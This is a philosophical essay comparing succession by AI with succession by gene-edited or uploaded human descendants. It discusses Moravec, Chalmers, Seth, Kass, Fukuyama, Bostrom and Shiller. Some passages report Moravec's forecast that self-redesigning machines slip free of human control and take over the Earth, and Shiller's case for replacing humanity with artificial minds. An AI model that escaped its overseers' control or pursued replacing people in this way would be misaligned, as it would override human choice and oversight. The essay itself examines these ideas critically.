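# Is being succeeded by AI morally different from being succeeded by enhanced posthuman descendants?

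## From 1988: robots as humanity's children, and minds moved out of bodies

In debates about humanity's long-term future, succession means the replacement of present-day humanity by other beings, whether or not anyone dies by violence. These debates focus mainly on two kinds of successor. A posthuman is a being descended or transformed from humans whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. An AI successor is an artificial mind that takes humanity's place as the main bearer of civilisation. Many people could accept or even welcome posthuman descendants but recoil from AI successors. Human beings as they now are disappear in both futures, so it is fair to ask how the two differ morally.

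Uploads complicate the distinction between posthumans and AI successors. An upload is a human mind reproduced in a computer, either by copying the brain or by gradually replacing it. It has a human past but runs on the same sort of hardware as an AI, so any principle for drawing the distinction has to account for uploads.

Comparisons of the two futures are often flawed because they set kind, long-lived posthumans beside an AI that exterminates its makers. The AI is worse in that comparison, but this shows only that extermination is bad. A caste of enhanced humans that exterminated everyone else would be just as bad. Three imagined cases leave out the killing.

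The *enhanced heirs* are gene-edited children. Their parents choose the edits, the children do the same for theirs, and after ten generations everyone is gene-edited. The *uploaded heirs* are living people who choose to have their minds moved into computers, until nobody remains in a biological body. The *machine heirs* are AIs trained on human culture. They take over running civilisation as people have fewer and fewer children and the last humans die of old age. In all three cases nobody kills anybody, and the successors live well.

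That last assumption is contestable. Nobody doubts that gene-edited people would have experiences, but people dispute whether an upload or an AI would. A civilisation of machines without experience would contain nobody for whom life could go well or badly. On most accounts, moral status (counting morally for one's own sake) depends at least partly on consciousness. The earliest arguments about succession were therefore largely about the substrate, the material a mind runs on.

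### Moravec's mind children

*Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, is the classic statement of the idea that machines might be welcome heirs. Moravec observed that humans have two inheritances, genes and culture. Genes live on in children and relatives, but much of what a person has learned dies with their brain. He argued that culture had so far needed human bodies to carry it but needed them less each year, and that it would pass from one generation of machines to the next once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. He wrote that human DNA would then be "out of a job", and described humanity as "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

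Moravec's argument depends on the word "progeny". In *Robot* (1999), he justified the word by arguing that intelligent machines will grow out of human work, learn human skills, and share human goals and values. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has since made a similar claim about AIs in general. Moravec thought that if the machines are children, the ordinary attitudes of parents apply. Parents hope their children will outdo them and do not regard the next generation as a catastrophe. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he concluded that humans should give these heirs every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

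Moravec also had a prudential argument. He told Charles Platt, who interviewed him for *Superhumanism* (1995), that humanity will sooner or later face something it cannot survive in its present form, such as an ice age, an unstable sun or a large comet. Beings able to live anywhere could survive it. He also found the prospect of humanity staying as it is dull, and asked whether anybody really wanted more millennia of "the same old human soap opera".

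Moravec imagined a comfortable transition. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) proposed taxing fully automated companies to pay everyone a pension, with the retirement age falling gradually towards birth. Human voters would keep control by writing the law into the companies' software. That control could fail in space, where a company's research division might survive its parent company's bankruptcy and keep redesigning itself without answering to voters. He thought the future belonged to these "wild" intelligences. He told Platt that humanity would not last long once they took an interest in the Earth, though the takeover would be "swift and painless". The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose used the word "horrific".

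Moravec's forecast thus differs somewhat from the case of the machine heirs, who displace nobody by force. The comparison with children is weakest here, because children ordinarily succeed their parents by outliving them, and a parent who accepts that has not agreed to be pushed aside, however painlessly. The machine heirs do fit the family pattern in this respect, but it is less certain that they fit it by keeping what they learned from their makers. Moravec himself expected the inbuilt laws of his wild machines to fade as they altered themselves, which would remove some of the reason for calling them children. Enhanced heirs might drift as far in ten generations, though, and people would still call them descendants.

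Moravec had little regard for enhanced heirs. In *After Life*, a magazine adaptation of his book, Moravec (1989) allowed that genetic engineering looks like the easy way for humans to keep up, but objected that the product would still consist of protein and neurons. Protein holds together only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure and tolerates radiation badly. Neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second, while electronic components switch billions of times. He concluded that a gene-engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", and that only "human chauvinists" would prefer it. He may well be right about the engineering, but as an argument about who should inherit, this assumes that the more capable heir is the better one, which is part of what a critic of machine succession denies.

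Moravec also wanted people alive today to be able to take part. He thought a long life would lose much of its point if one spent it listening to superior machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. His answer was uploading, which nearly erases the line between being succeeded by AI and being succeeded by enhanced descendants. In the 1994 essay, people who convert themselves into machines give up their legal standing as humans, take a severance payment and leave the Earth. In space these "ex-humans" meet the orphaned company divisions, and their different origins become hard to see as the two groups trade design tips. Moravec wrote that humanity will then have either produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something new, "depending on your point of view".

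Others of the period distinguished no more sharply between AI and enhanced humans. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected people to replace every part of body and brain and so become machines. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) saw little sense in talking of "us" and "them", and answered his title's question with a yes, adding that the robots "will be our children". The Extropians, a group of transhumanists (people who favour using technology to go beyond present human limits) that formed in California around 1988, embraced both uploading and genetic improvement. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later centred his forecasts on the merger of humans and machines. In a 2005 passage quoted in Stewart's *The human biological advantage over AI* (2024), he predicted that technical progress would become too fast for "unenhanced human intelligence" to follow, which suggests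 that enhanced people could keep up. If people become the machines, nobody is left to be succeeded and the question of which succession is worse hardly arises, but it returns if machines take over without people having become them.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

All of this assumes that a mind can survive without its neurons. According to Platt, Moravec had the core of his argument for that at school. When another pupil maintained that no machine could ever be truly human, Moravec asked him to imagine replacing a person's neurons, one at a time, with artificial parts that do the same work, and to say at what point the person would stop being human.

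Moravec imagines surgery that moves an adult's mind into a computer while the patient is awake. A robot surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the exposed brain, scans the top few millimetres and writes a program that models that tissue. Patient and surgeon compare the program's signals with those of the tissue and adjust the program until the two nearly match. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes override the tissue and feed the program's output to the rest of the brain. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the idle tissue and moves down a layer. At the end the skull is empty and the mind runs on the computer. The surgeon withdraws the hand, the old body dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient opens a new pair of eyes.

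The button is a weaker test than it appears, because if the program reproduces the layer's output exactly, the patient will report that nothing has changed, whatever has happened to the patient's experience. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) He defended a principle of organisational invariance, which holds that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experiences. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which each state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs. It omits what the components are made of. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine how the system is disposed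 to behave, and for a brain the level of single neurons is probably enough.

Chalmers argued by reducing the opposite view to absurdity. He supposed that a silicon duplicate of him, called Robot, shares his organisation but has no experience. He then imagined a series of cases between the two. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron and turns the same inputs into the same outputs. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and so on until no neurons remain. Behaviour stays the same throughout. Experience is present at the start and, by assumption, absent at the end, so it must either vanish at a single step or fade along the way.

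If experience vanishes at a single step, then swapping one neuron, or perhaps a few molecules within it, ends a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law contains a jump like that. If experience fades gradually, then someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has only faint experiences. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a distant rumble. He reasons exactly as well as Chalmers does. Joe would have to be conscious, rational and attentive, yet mistaken about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers found this much harder to believe than the alternative, that experience does not fade and Robot was conscious all along.

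John Searle, a philosopher who had long denied that running a program could be enough for a mind, imagined the middle of the series differently. The patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in the brain could underlie such horror, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done anyway. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raised another objection, which he calls the audience problem, in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024). The people whom the argument is supposed to persuade already doubt that silicon supports consciousness, so they have no reason to trust what a half-silicon person seems to report about their own experience. This somewhat weakens Chalmers's argument, which relies on the rule that rational beings are generally right about their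 own experience, because people have only observed that rule holding in beings with ordinary brains.

In Chalmers's second thought experiment, a silicon copy of one small brain circuit is installed beside the original, with a switch between them. If silicon gave different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would make a red apple look blue and then red again, yet the subject would notice nothing, even while paying full attention. Chalmers thought these "dancing qualia" were even harder to accept, and they support a stronger conclusion, that the duplicate has the same experiences as the original, not just some experiences. He offered the whole argument as one from plausibility. It makes it harder to deny that silicon can be conscious, but a determined opponent can still accept the implausible consequences.

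The conclusion is also limited to systems that duplicate a brain's organisation. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent with consciousness being impossible without neurons, glia and the like, since the laws of nature may allow no other material to realise the required organisation. Chalmers accepted that if silicon cannot do a neuron's job, there is no silicon duplicate for the principle to apply to.

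Uploaded heirs are attempts to duplicate human brains, so the neuron-replacement argument applies to them if the duplication succeeds. It does not apply to machine heirs, because training an AI on human culture gives it what people have written and recorded but does not copy the wiring of anybody's brain. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec included among the gentler routes to immortality a portable computer that accompanies its owner through life, learns to predict every response, fools the owner's friends on the telephone, and takes over in a mechanical body when the owner dies. He counted this as a transfer of mind. By Chalmers's standard the computer is only a very good mimic, and it is far more like the machine heirs than like the surgeon's patient. It might be conscious for some other reason, but the neuron-replacement argument gives no grounds for thinking so.

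Even for the uploads, the case for consciousness is incomplete. In the same essay, the surgeon occasionally merges several simulated clumps of neurons into one equivalent but more efficient program, which may not preserve the organisation at a fine enough grain. After the transfer, the patient turns a speed control up a thousandfold. Chalmers conceded that his switch experiment cannot directly compare systems running at very different speeds, though he saw little reason why speed should matter. The patient then suppresses boredom and later enlarges memory. Each such change makes the upload less of a duplicate of the original brain, so confidence in its consciousness has to rest on a broader theory.

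### Whether consciousness needs living tissue

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, makes the most developed recent case against that wider theory. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues against computational functionalism, the view that the right kind of computation is sufficient for consciousness. In a Turing machine, the abstract model behind every digital computer, only the order of the steps matters. Brains work in continuous time, with electromagnetic fields and freely diffusing chemicals, and a digital machine can approximate such processes but generally can't reproduce them exactly. Some biological functions, such as metabolism, also require particular materials. Seth therefore proposes that consciousness may be a property of living systems only, though he allows that life need not be carbon-based.

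This view bears on neuron replacement. In Alex O'Connor's 2026 interview *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, Seth argues that some neurons interact with the brain's metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate its metabolism as well. The chip that does "precisely the same job" as a neuron might then have to be alive itself. This doesn't refute Chalmers's principle, which concerns only true duplicates, but there may be no silicon duplicates for it to apply to.

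Critics have challenged both halves of the proposal. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth examines may not be unique to living things, in which case an engineer could perhaps supply them without making anything alive. A contributor to the forum discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* answered the old saying that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet by observing that a simulated calculator really does add. Neither example settles the point at issue, which is whether a simulated brain is more like the hurricane or the calculator.

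Seth thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely along current trajectories but becomes more plausible as machines grow more brain-like or life-like. He thinks people overrate the chances because they prize language as the mark of a human mind and then project the rest of the mind onto whatever talks. His prize essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, published in January 2026, restates the case for a general readership. Other researchers check AI systems for the functions that the leading scientific theories of consciousness describe. An influential 2023 review of this kind, by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, considered only theories compatible with computational functionalism and acknowledged that its conclusions depended on that assumption. The two approaches therefore disagree more about computational functionalism than about the AI systems themselves. Seth says that no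 definitive answer is possible while there is no consensus on what suffices for consciousness, and that seems right. There is therefore a real chance that the machine heirs would have no experiences, and we have no good way to estimate it.

If Seth is right, however, the line runs between flesh and silicon rather than between humanity's descendants and its machines, and uploaded heirs fall on the wrong side with machine heirs, even if they keep their human memories. Stewart explicitly draws a similar line on the question of succession. In his view, only a being with a central nervous system can feel pain and love, and only a being that feels them can build a lasting ethics, so AI has no rightful claim to lead. He holds that a nervous system "must be grown" and that nobody can manufacture or simulate one, but he asserts this more than he argues for it. His view would also disqualify an upload,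 however virtuous. Anyone who rejects AI successors on biological grounds has to be ready to reject uploads too, and many transhumanists are not.

### Survivor or copy

Even if uploads are conscious, the person who wakes in the computer may not be the one who lay down on the operating table. Chalmers's argument cannot settle this, because two different beings can have exactly similar experiences. He touched on the matter only in passing, when he limited the switched circuit in his second experiment to a small part of the brain. If half the brain were replaced at once, he remarked, one might reasonably say that a new person had come into existence.

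Moravec rejected what he called *body identity*, the view that a person is a particular body. On that view, a copy is a "self-deluded imposter" and a process that destroys the original kills the person. He argued instead for *pattern identity*, which holds that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". If the process continues, so does the person. He compared a person to a written message, which remains one message however many copies are in print and is lost only when the last copy is.

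The hard case is duplication, as when a machine scans a traveller, takes the body apart and sends the information to two receivers that each build a perfect copy. Moravec held that both copies are the traveller. On his view, if somebody destroys one immediately, nobody has died, because everything that person might have thought or done is still possible through the other. If both live for a year, they have become two people, and destroying either is murder. Between these two cases, the loss is a matter of degree. Oddly, the definition implies that ordinary life also involves some loss, since a year of it changes a person's pattern too. Moravec could reply that this is his point, and that people lose no more by uploading than by growing older.

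People tend to trust the gradual operation more than a scan. A scan may leave the original lying there, plainly outside the computer, which makes it hard to believe that disposing of the body is a formality. The gradual operation leaves no intact original, and the patient's train of thought never breaks. Moravec regarded the preference as a misunderstanding. He had some reason to, because after either procedure the same information is in the machine and the same tissue is gone. If the surgeon kept the removed layers and reassembled them, there would again be a second claimant to the patient's identity. Those who think continuity matters so much must explain why, since dreamless sleep and anaesthesia interrupt the stream of thought and everyone expects to survive them.

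Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* contrasts two general views of what we are: animalism, on which each of us is a human organism, and the psychological approach, on which each of us is something like a mind. If animalism is true, our heirs would not survive as uploads, whichever method they chose, because no method transfers the organism. On the psychological approach they may well survive, depending on which mental connections count and whether those connections must run through a single brain. Many people think that they would go wherever their brain went in a transplant, which favours the psychological approach, though a transplant, unlike an upload, moves a living part of the body.

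Whether uploading humanity would be a succession depends on which of these views is right. If the patients survive, it is hardly a succession at all, because the same people are there afterwards in different bodies. In the case of the enhanced heirs, by contrast, everyone now living has been dead for centuries. If the patients do not survive, the assumption that nobody kills anybody fails, because each volunteer has undergone a fatal operation that they expected to survive. The beings who wake up are then AI successors with human memories and false beliefs about their own past. Even if these successors lived splendidly, most people who chose to upload would not have got the survival they were choosing.

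A person who survived uploading might still not survive in the long run. Moravec expected uploads to trade memories and skills until each remembered mostly other people's experiences, and until concepts of life, death and identity lost their present meaning. He was cheerful about this. But by his own definition, a pattern that has changed enough is somebody else, so even the uploaded heirs might eventually be succeeded by different people.

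## From 1997: the dispute over genetically enhanced descendants

Enhanced heirs raise none of these doubts about silicon or survival, because they have ordinary brains and nobody expects to wake up as one of them. They face different objections, many of which date from the years after early 1997, when news broke that scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult sheep's cell. Bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to alter human nature, saw cloning as a step towards engineered people. They wrote about altered humans and hardly mentioned AI, but some of their objections count against any artificial successor, while others count only against alteration.

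### What the bioconservatives feared

Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist who later chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, defended revulsion as a source of moral insight in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), which first appeared in a magazine in 1997. He granted that revulsion is not an argument but held that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. Few people, he said, could give an argument that matches their horror at incest between father and daughter, yet nobody distrusts the horror for that reason. Kass put the burden of proof on anyone who dismisses a widespread revulsion as superstition.

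By this test AI may do worse than gene editing, since many people who could accept enhanced great-grandchildren recoil from mechanical ones. But revulsion has been a poor guide to new ways of having children, so it is at most a reason to look for something wrong. In the 1970s, for example, people wrongly predicted that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer severe psychological damage.

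Kass's objection concerned procreation. In his view, two people who have a child in the ordinary way give existence to someone formed, as they were, "by what we are". A maker works from intention and design, and stands above the product as its superior. Kass thought that cloning and genetic design turn begetting into making, and that this is a form of despotism however kind the parents may be. He also thought that a couple who have a child say yes to whatever child turns up, and so accept their own "replacement" and give up control over what follows. He therefore had no objection to being succeeded, only to the present generation specifying its successors.

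This objection counts more against AI, because an edited child still has two parents and a mostly inherited genome, while a machine is entirely human-made. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because engineers who train an AI on human writing do not choose most of what it learns, including a great deal about people. In that limited sense, what we are shapes it too.

Kass (2003) also argued, in *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, that seriousness, love and the wish for children all depend on living in a body that ages and dies. If nobody declined, the old would have no reason to make way for the young, and "a world of longevity is increasingly a world hostile to children". Enhanced heirs would still have bodies and parents, and they would still die unless someone edited their genes to prevent it. The argument applies most strongly to uploaded heirs, who had these things and gave them up. A machine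 never had a human life cycle to lose. Still, if Kass is right about how good these things are, a civilisation of machines would be worse for lacking them, even if no individual machine had grounds for complaint.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worried more about politics. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he wanted to steer technology towards therapy and away from redesigning the species. He held that human dignity rests on what he called Factor X, a complex bundle of traits found only in human beings. In *Transhumanism* (2004), he argued that equal rights depend on the belief that everyone shares this essence and that it matters far more than differences in colour, beauty and intelligence. He wrote that societies had taken a long and painful time to draw a "red line" around the human being. He asked what rights people would claim against those left behind if they turned themselves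 into something superior. He later told Joseph Walker, in the interview *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, that he did not much expect anyone to breed a race of slaves. He thought it more likely that elites would gradually set themselves apart genetically, as better-fed aristocrats once stood taller than their peasants.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that one group can gain moral recognition without another losing it. Western societies extended full status to women, non-white people and men without property without taking it from anyone else. People of very unequal abilities also live under the same law in these societies. For example, the tallest nine-tenths of the population could in principle gang up on the shortest tenth, but they do not. Bostrom expected enhanced and unenhanced people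 to overlap along a continuum, making it unlikely that they would split into two hostile camps.

AI threatens the *idea* of human equality less than enhancement does, because it doesn't change who counts as human or make any child grow up as a lower grade of human. It is a greater threat to equality of power. Bostrom's reassurance relies on overlapping abilities and on no small group being able to overpower the rest, and neither condition would hold once machine heirs ran everything. He recognized this difficulty in the same paper, where he said that anyone creating a being able to take over the planet would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations. His example was a superintelligent machine.

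The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas considered how enhancement would affect the child. In a sentence that Bostrom quotes, he feared that people who know their heredity was programmed may lose "the essentially symmetrical relations between free and equal human beings". Ordinary parents have power over a child for some years, but they did not design the child. Bostrom answered that a daughter whose parents choose her genes is as free as she would have been if chance had chosen them, and freer if the genes widen her abilities. His answer works less well for a machine, because parents who edit for memory or health leave the child to find her own purposes, whereas an AI developer tries to determine the machine's goals. Habermas's objection therefore counts more against AI, provided that a machine can be wronged. But it is a complaint that successors could make against their makers, and it gives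 the makers no reason to think they have lost anything themselves.

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objected to the attitude behind enhancement. In a working paper that Kass quotes, he called it "hyperagency", an ambition to remake nature to suit our purposes, and contrasted it with an appreciation of life as a gift. Kass agreed in part, but pointed out that nature's gifts include smallpox and Alzheimer's disease. We can't decide which gifts to keep by gratitude alone, so Sandel must also claim that human nature in particular is good. His objection seems to apply about equally to enhanced descendants and AI successors. Parents who order traits and engineers who build a successor to specification may have the same craving for mastery, but a society could also drift into either future without anyone having that craving.

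The environmental writer Bill McKibben feared a loss of meaning. In *Enough* (2003), he argued that people whose parents had bought their talents could no longer be sure that their achievements were their own. Kass had a similar worry about drugs and implants. He thought that people whose mood is lifted by a pill can't make sense of the change as they could if a friend's arrival had caused it. These objections have less force against machine heirs, because a machine has no earlier, unaided self whose efforts the engineering pushes aside. But humans living alongside the machines would grow old in a world where anything they might achieve had already been done better, and so would face much the same loss of meaning that McKibben feared for engineered children.

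### Altering human nature and ending it

If the only rule is to leave human nature alone, being succeeded by AI is more acceptable than being succeeded by enhanced descendants. *Toward a More Communitarian Future?*, a review of Fukuyama's book, reports his view that biotechnology is the greatest threat to liberalism because it alone could remake the nature that liberal democracy was designed to serve. When Walker interviewed him, Fukuyama admitted that the internet had proved much more disruptive than he expected, but he still called the challenge from biotechnology "more fundamental", since it could change human nature as well as human behaviour. If AI succeeds us, the last people alive will have the same fears and attachments as their ancestors, and will die as people always have. After ten generations of genetic editing, by contrast, there may be nobody left whom Fukuyama would recognise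 as fully human.

Human nature exists only in living humans, so it would disappear with them even if nobody had altered it, just as an uncorrupted language disappears with its last speaker. Enhancement is worse than AI succession if the wrong lies in tampering with human nature, but AI succession is worse if what matters is that some creatures go on living human lives, because enhanced descendants would at least keep much of what we are. Kass and Fukuyama are better understood in the second way, because their aims require that someone still has human nature. Kass praised procreation for renewing "human possibility", and Fukuyama wanted to protect human nature because people's rights depend on it.

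### Who gets to be posthuman

Bostrom distinguished two meanings of "dignity", a moral status that entitles its holder to basic respect and a kind of excellence that people have in varying degrees. He saw no reason why posthumans should lack either. Kass had warned that mastery of human nature leads to the society of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom replied that the people in the novel are not posthuman, since their rulers have deliberately stunted them and most of their capacities are below ours. Dignity in the modern sense, he wrote, lies in what we are and might become, "not in our pedigree or our causal origin". He wanted moral recognition for all who need it, "flesh or silicon". A transhumanist who rejects pedigree as a reason to exclude enhanced people cannot easily use it to exclude machines.

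Another reason transhumanists have for preferring posthumans is that people now alive might become them. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom argued both that being posthuman could be good and that becoming posthuman could be good for us. The second claim requires the person to survive the change. If somebody gradually remade an ordinary man called Bloggs into the composer Haydn, Bloggs would lose all his memories, goals and character, and he very likely would not survive.

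Enhancement need not be like that, because it can add without erasing. Bostrom thought the case for survival strongest when seven conditions hold:

- the change adds or improves capacities without sacrificing old ones;
- it happens gradually, over a long period;
- the person freely and competently chooses each step;
- the new capacities leave room to exercise the old ones from time to time;
- the person keeps their memories and many of their basic desires;
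- they keep many of their relationships;
- the change fits their life story and their idea of themselves.

He did not require all seven, because growing up would also fail a test that strict. An adult has powers that no infant has and remembers nothing of infancy, yet nobody thinks it is a misfortune for a child to grow up.

*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit to challenge this line of thought. Transhumanists who believe that people could survive uploading tend to share Moravec's view that a person is a pattern, but the paper argues that survival matters in the way people ordinarily suppose only if that view is false. Transhumanists would then need one theory of the self to show that they can become posthuman and another to explain why they should want to. Bostrom (2005) had a partial answer in *Transhumanist Values*. He wrote that people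 can care about things other than their own survival, and might be satisfied if some parts of themselves flourished in a being who was no longer strictly them.

Gradual uploading could meet most of the seven conditions. Enhanced descendants cannot meet them, because they are new people. Today's parents do not turn into their edited descendants, any more than they turn into machines. So the hope of taking part is a reason to prefer uploaded heirs to both enhanced descendants and AI, but not to prefer either of those two to the other.

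The remaining consideration is the welfare of whoever comes next. Bostrom remarked that we may prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile than those of the humans who would otherwise exist. He added that this reason holds even if we could never become posthuman ourselves. As he stated it, the reason also doesn't require the posthumans to have human parents.

### From better children to artificial ones

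The philosopher Derek Shiller followed that reasoning to its conclusion in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumed that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity to love, and that leaving out our defects will be comparatively easy. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction much more than for happiness, so they age, want things they cannot have and treat each other cruelly. Shiller saw no need to pass these defects on to artificial minds.

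He then added a moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, under which we ought to make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make future generations much better off, even if different beings come to exist as a result. The last clause addresses a well-known puzzle. Large choices about the future usually alter who is born, so the people who later live with a ruined climate may owe their existence to the policies that ruined it. Most of us still think it wrong to enrich ourselves at their expense. Shiller argued that anyone who accepts this duty not to harm should also accept a duty to benefit. If each option brings different people into existence, "lowering well-being" can only mean choosing a worse-off population over a better-off one, and failing to benefit the future means the same thing. Nearly every policy with distant effects also does some harm, so if the benefits carried no weight,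 we could hardly adopt any.

The argument is linked to gene editing by the principle of Procreative Beneficence, which the bioethicist Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001. Under this principle, prospective parents should select, from the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. Savulescu had medical choices about human embryos in mind. Shiller observed that if artificial offspring would have better lives than biological ones, the same principle seems to favour having artificial offspring, and that being made of silicon is morally irrelevant. Land, energy and effort are limited, and artificial beings might turn them into more well-being than humans can. Shiller concluded that once such beings are possible, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them.

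He ruled out force and suicide. People would have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would live in comfort with their artificial offspring for company. Nobody would lose the right to have natural children. He left open whether replacement is a duty, and called it only "the good and decent thing" for the species to do. He was recommending, as a policy, something very close to the case of the machine heirs.

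Shiller considered three objections. Some people think that imperfection gives life depth. He replied that humans are unlikely to have just the right amount of misery by chance, and that designers could give their creations whichever flaws benefit them. Others would keep humans for the sake of diversity, but he thought that artificial beings could vary far more than humans do, and that small human communities could survive if the species had value in itself. The third objection is that we could perfect human beings instead. He answered that evolution did not build bodies for easy repair, that genes affect character through complex interactions with the environment, and that even perfected humans would need food and a lot of space. These are practical points, much like Moravec's complaints about protein. If editing humans became as cheap and effective as building machines, Shiller's argument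 would give no reason to prefer either machines or enhanced descendants.

The argument is hard to reject for anyone who wants enhanced children purely because they would have better lives. Shiller admitted that a sceptic might treat it as a refutation of its own premises, and he named three ways to resist it: doubting that artificial minds are possible or that we could recognise them, believing that something in us is irreplaceable, and holding that we owe future generations little. In a footnote, he also found it about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth, which may make some readers examine the premises more closely.

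Shiller's argument has two further weak points. First, the Future Beneficence Principle applies only when we would sacrifice comparatively little, and the end of humanity seems a small sacrifice only if people's wish for humanity to continue counts for little. Shiller discounts that wish as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. Second, Savulescu's principle is advice to parents about their own possible children. To extend it to artificial beings, Shiller has to treat descent as irrelevant, which his opponents dispute.

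### What descent could mean

The best-known defence of partiality towards humans is Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. Williams, a British moral philosopher, denied that people who put humans first must believe that humans matter most to the universe, since they may simply prefer humans. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who study us and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. If a human agreed with them, he thought, the right response would be to ask whose side that person was on. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called this sort of loyalty "speciesist", but loyalty to one's family is partial too, and few people think they should give up their relatives for kinder and cleverer strangers.

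Williams's aliens propose to remove people who want to stay, however, and the machine heirs remove nobody. Loyalty to the species may not favour the enhanced heirs, either, if ten generations of editing produce a different species. What they have is descent. Opponents of AI succession sometimes bring this out with a fable. Chimpanzees might give way to humans by slow change, with every generation raising the next. Or they might keep llamas for meat until the llamas grew wise and good, gently sterilised the chimpanzees and took over the planet. Most people feel that the chimpanzees have an heir in the first story and only a replacement in the second. (In reality humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor, but the contrast does not depend on that.)

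The fable is not quite fair to AI, because sterilising someone is an attack, even when it is done gently, and the llamas got nothing from the chimpanzees except feed. Suppose instead that the chimpanzees choose to have fewer young and teach the llamas everything they know. The second story is still sadder than the first, but much less so. The only remaining difference is descent, and it is not obvious what that consists of.

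Genes are the most obvious link between people and their distant descendants, but an individual's genetic link to any one of those descendants is tiny. Each child gets half its genes from each parent, so the expected share from one particular ancestor *n* generations back is (1/2)ⁿ. At ten generations that is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%, even without genetic editing. DNA also passes down in a limited number of blocks, so many ancestors at that distance contribute nothing. If someone has two children, four grandchildren and so on, and the lines never cross, they have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. The expected shares add up to one whole genome, but it is spread so thinly across them that no single descendant is noticeably that person's heir. If lineage is worth caring about over such distances, it has to be the lineage of a population or a culture.

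As a population, the enhanced heirs plainly descend from us, because their gene pool is an altered version of ours and an unbroken chain of parents connects them to people alive now. The machine heirs have no such chain. But families do not treat genes as essential. An adopted daughter inherits the family's stories, habits and quarrels as fully as anyone. Walker suggested to Fukuyama that AIs would be our descendants "in a cultural sense", and Moravec's comparison with children relied on the same idea.

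Training on human culture may not be enough to make an AI an heir. A historian can know more about Rome than any Roman did without becoming Roman. The adopted daughter belongs because people brought her up. They answered her questions, corrected her and were sometimes corrected by her, and in time she took over part of what they had been doing. An AI that people had brought up in a similar way, and that carried on their institutions and arguments as a participant, would have a fair claim to be an heir, and a much stronger one than an AI that had only absorbed the record of human culture. The description of the machine heirs fits both kinds of AI.

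A claim to be humanity's heir is also easier to lose if it rests on culture than if it rests on descent. Enhanced heirs who forgot every human language, law and story would still be humanity's descendants, though disappointing ones. If machine heirs discarded what they had learned from people, their only connection to humanity would be that humans once built them.

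## From 2004: whether a successor would keep human values

Even if a successor has a good claim to be humanity's heir, we can still ask what it will do with the world. Researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what its makers or humanity want, made this the main question about AI successors. They feared a clever successor that thrives by its own standards but cares about nothing that people value. Enhanced descendants can lose human values too, but they seem much less likely to end up like this, which many people see as the real difference between the two kinds of succession.

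### Competition among posthumans

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) argues that competition could remove everything valuable from a posthuman world without any catastrophe, contrary to the belief that evolution leads to better forms of life. In one scenario, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, buying arithmetic from one company, hiring a language module from another, and letting an executive module manage their affairs. Uploads who prefer to think for themselves, as some people prefer to grow their own vegetables, are less efficient and gradually lose out. The result could be a society full of structures far more intelligent than any human, but with nobody in it who is conscious. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious, but those who prosper do only repetitive work, and humour, love and sport disappear because they give no competitive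 advantage.

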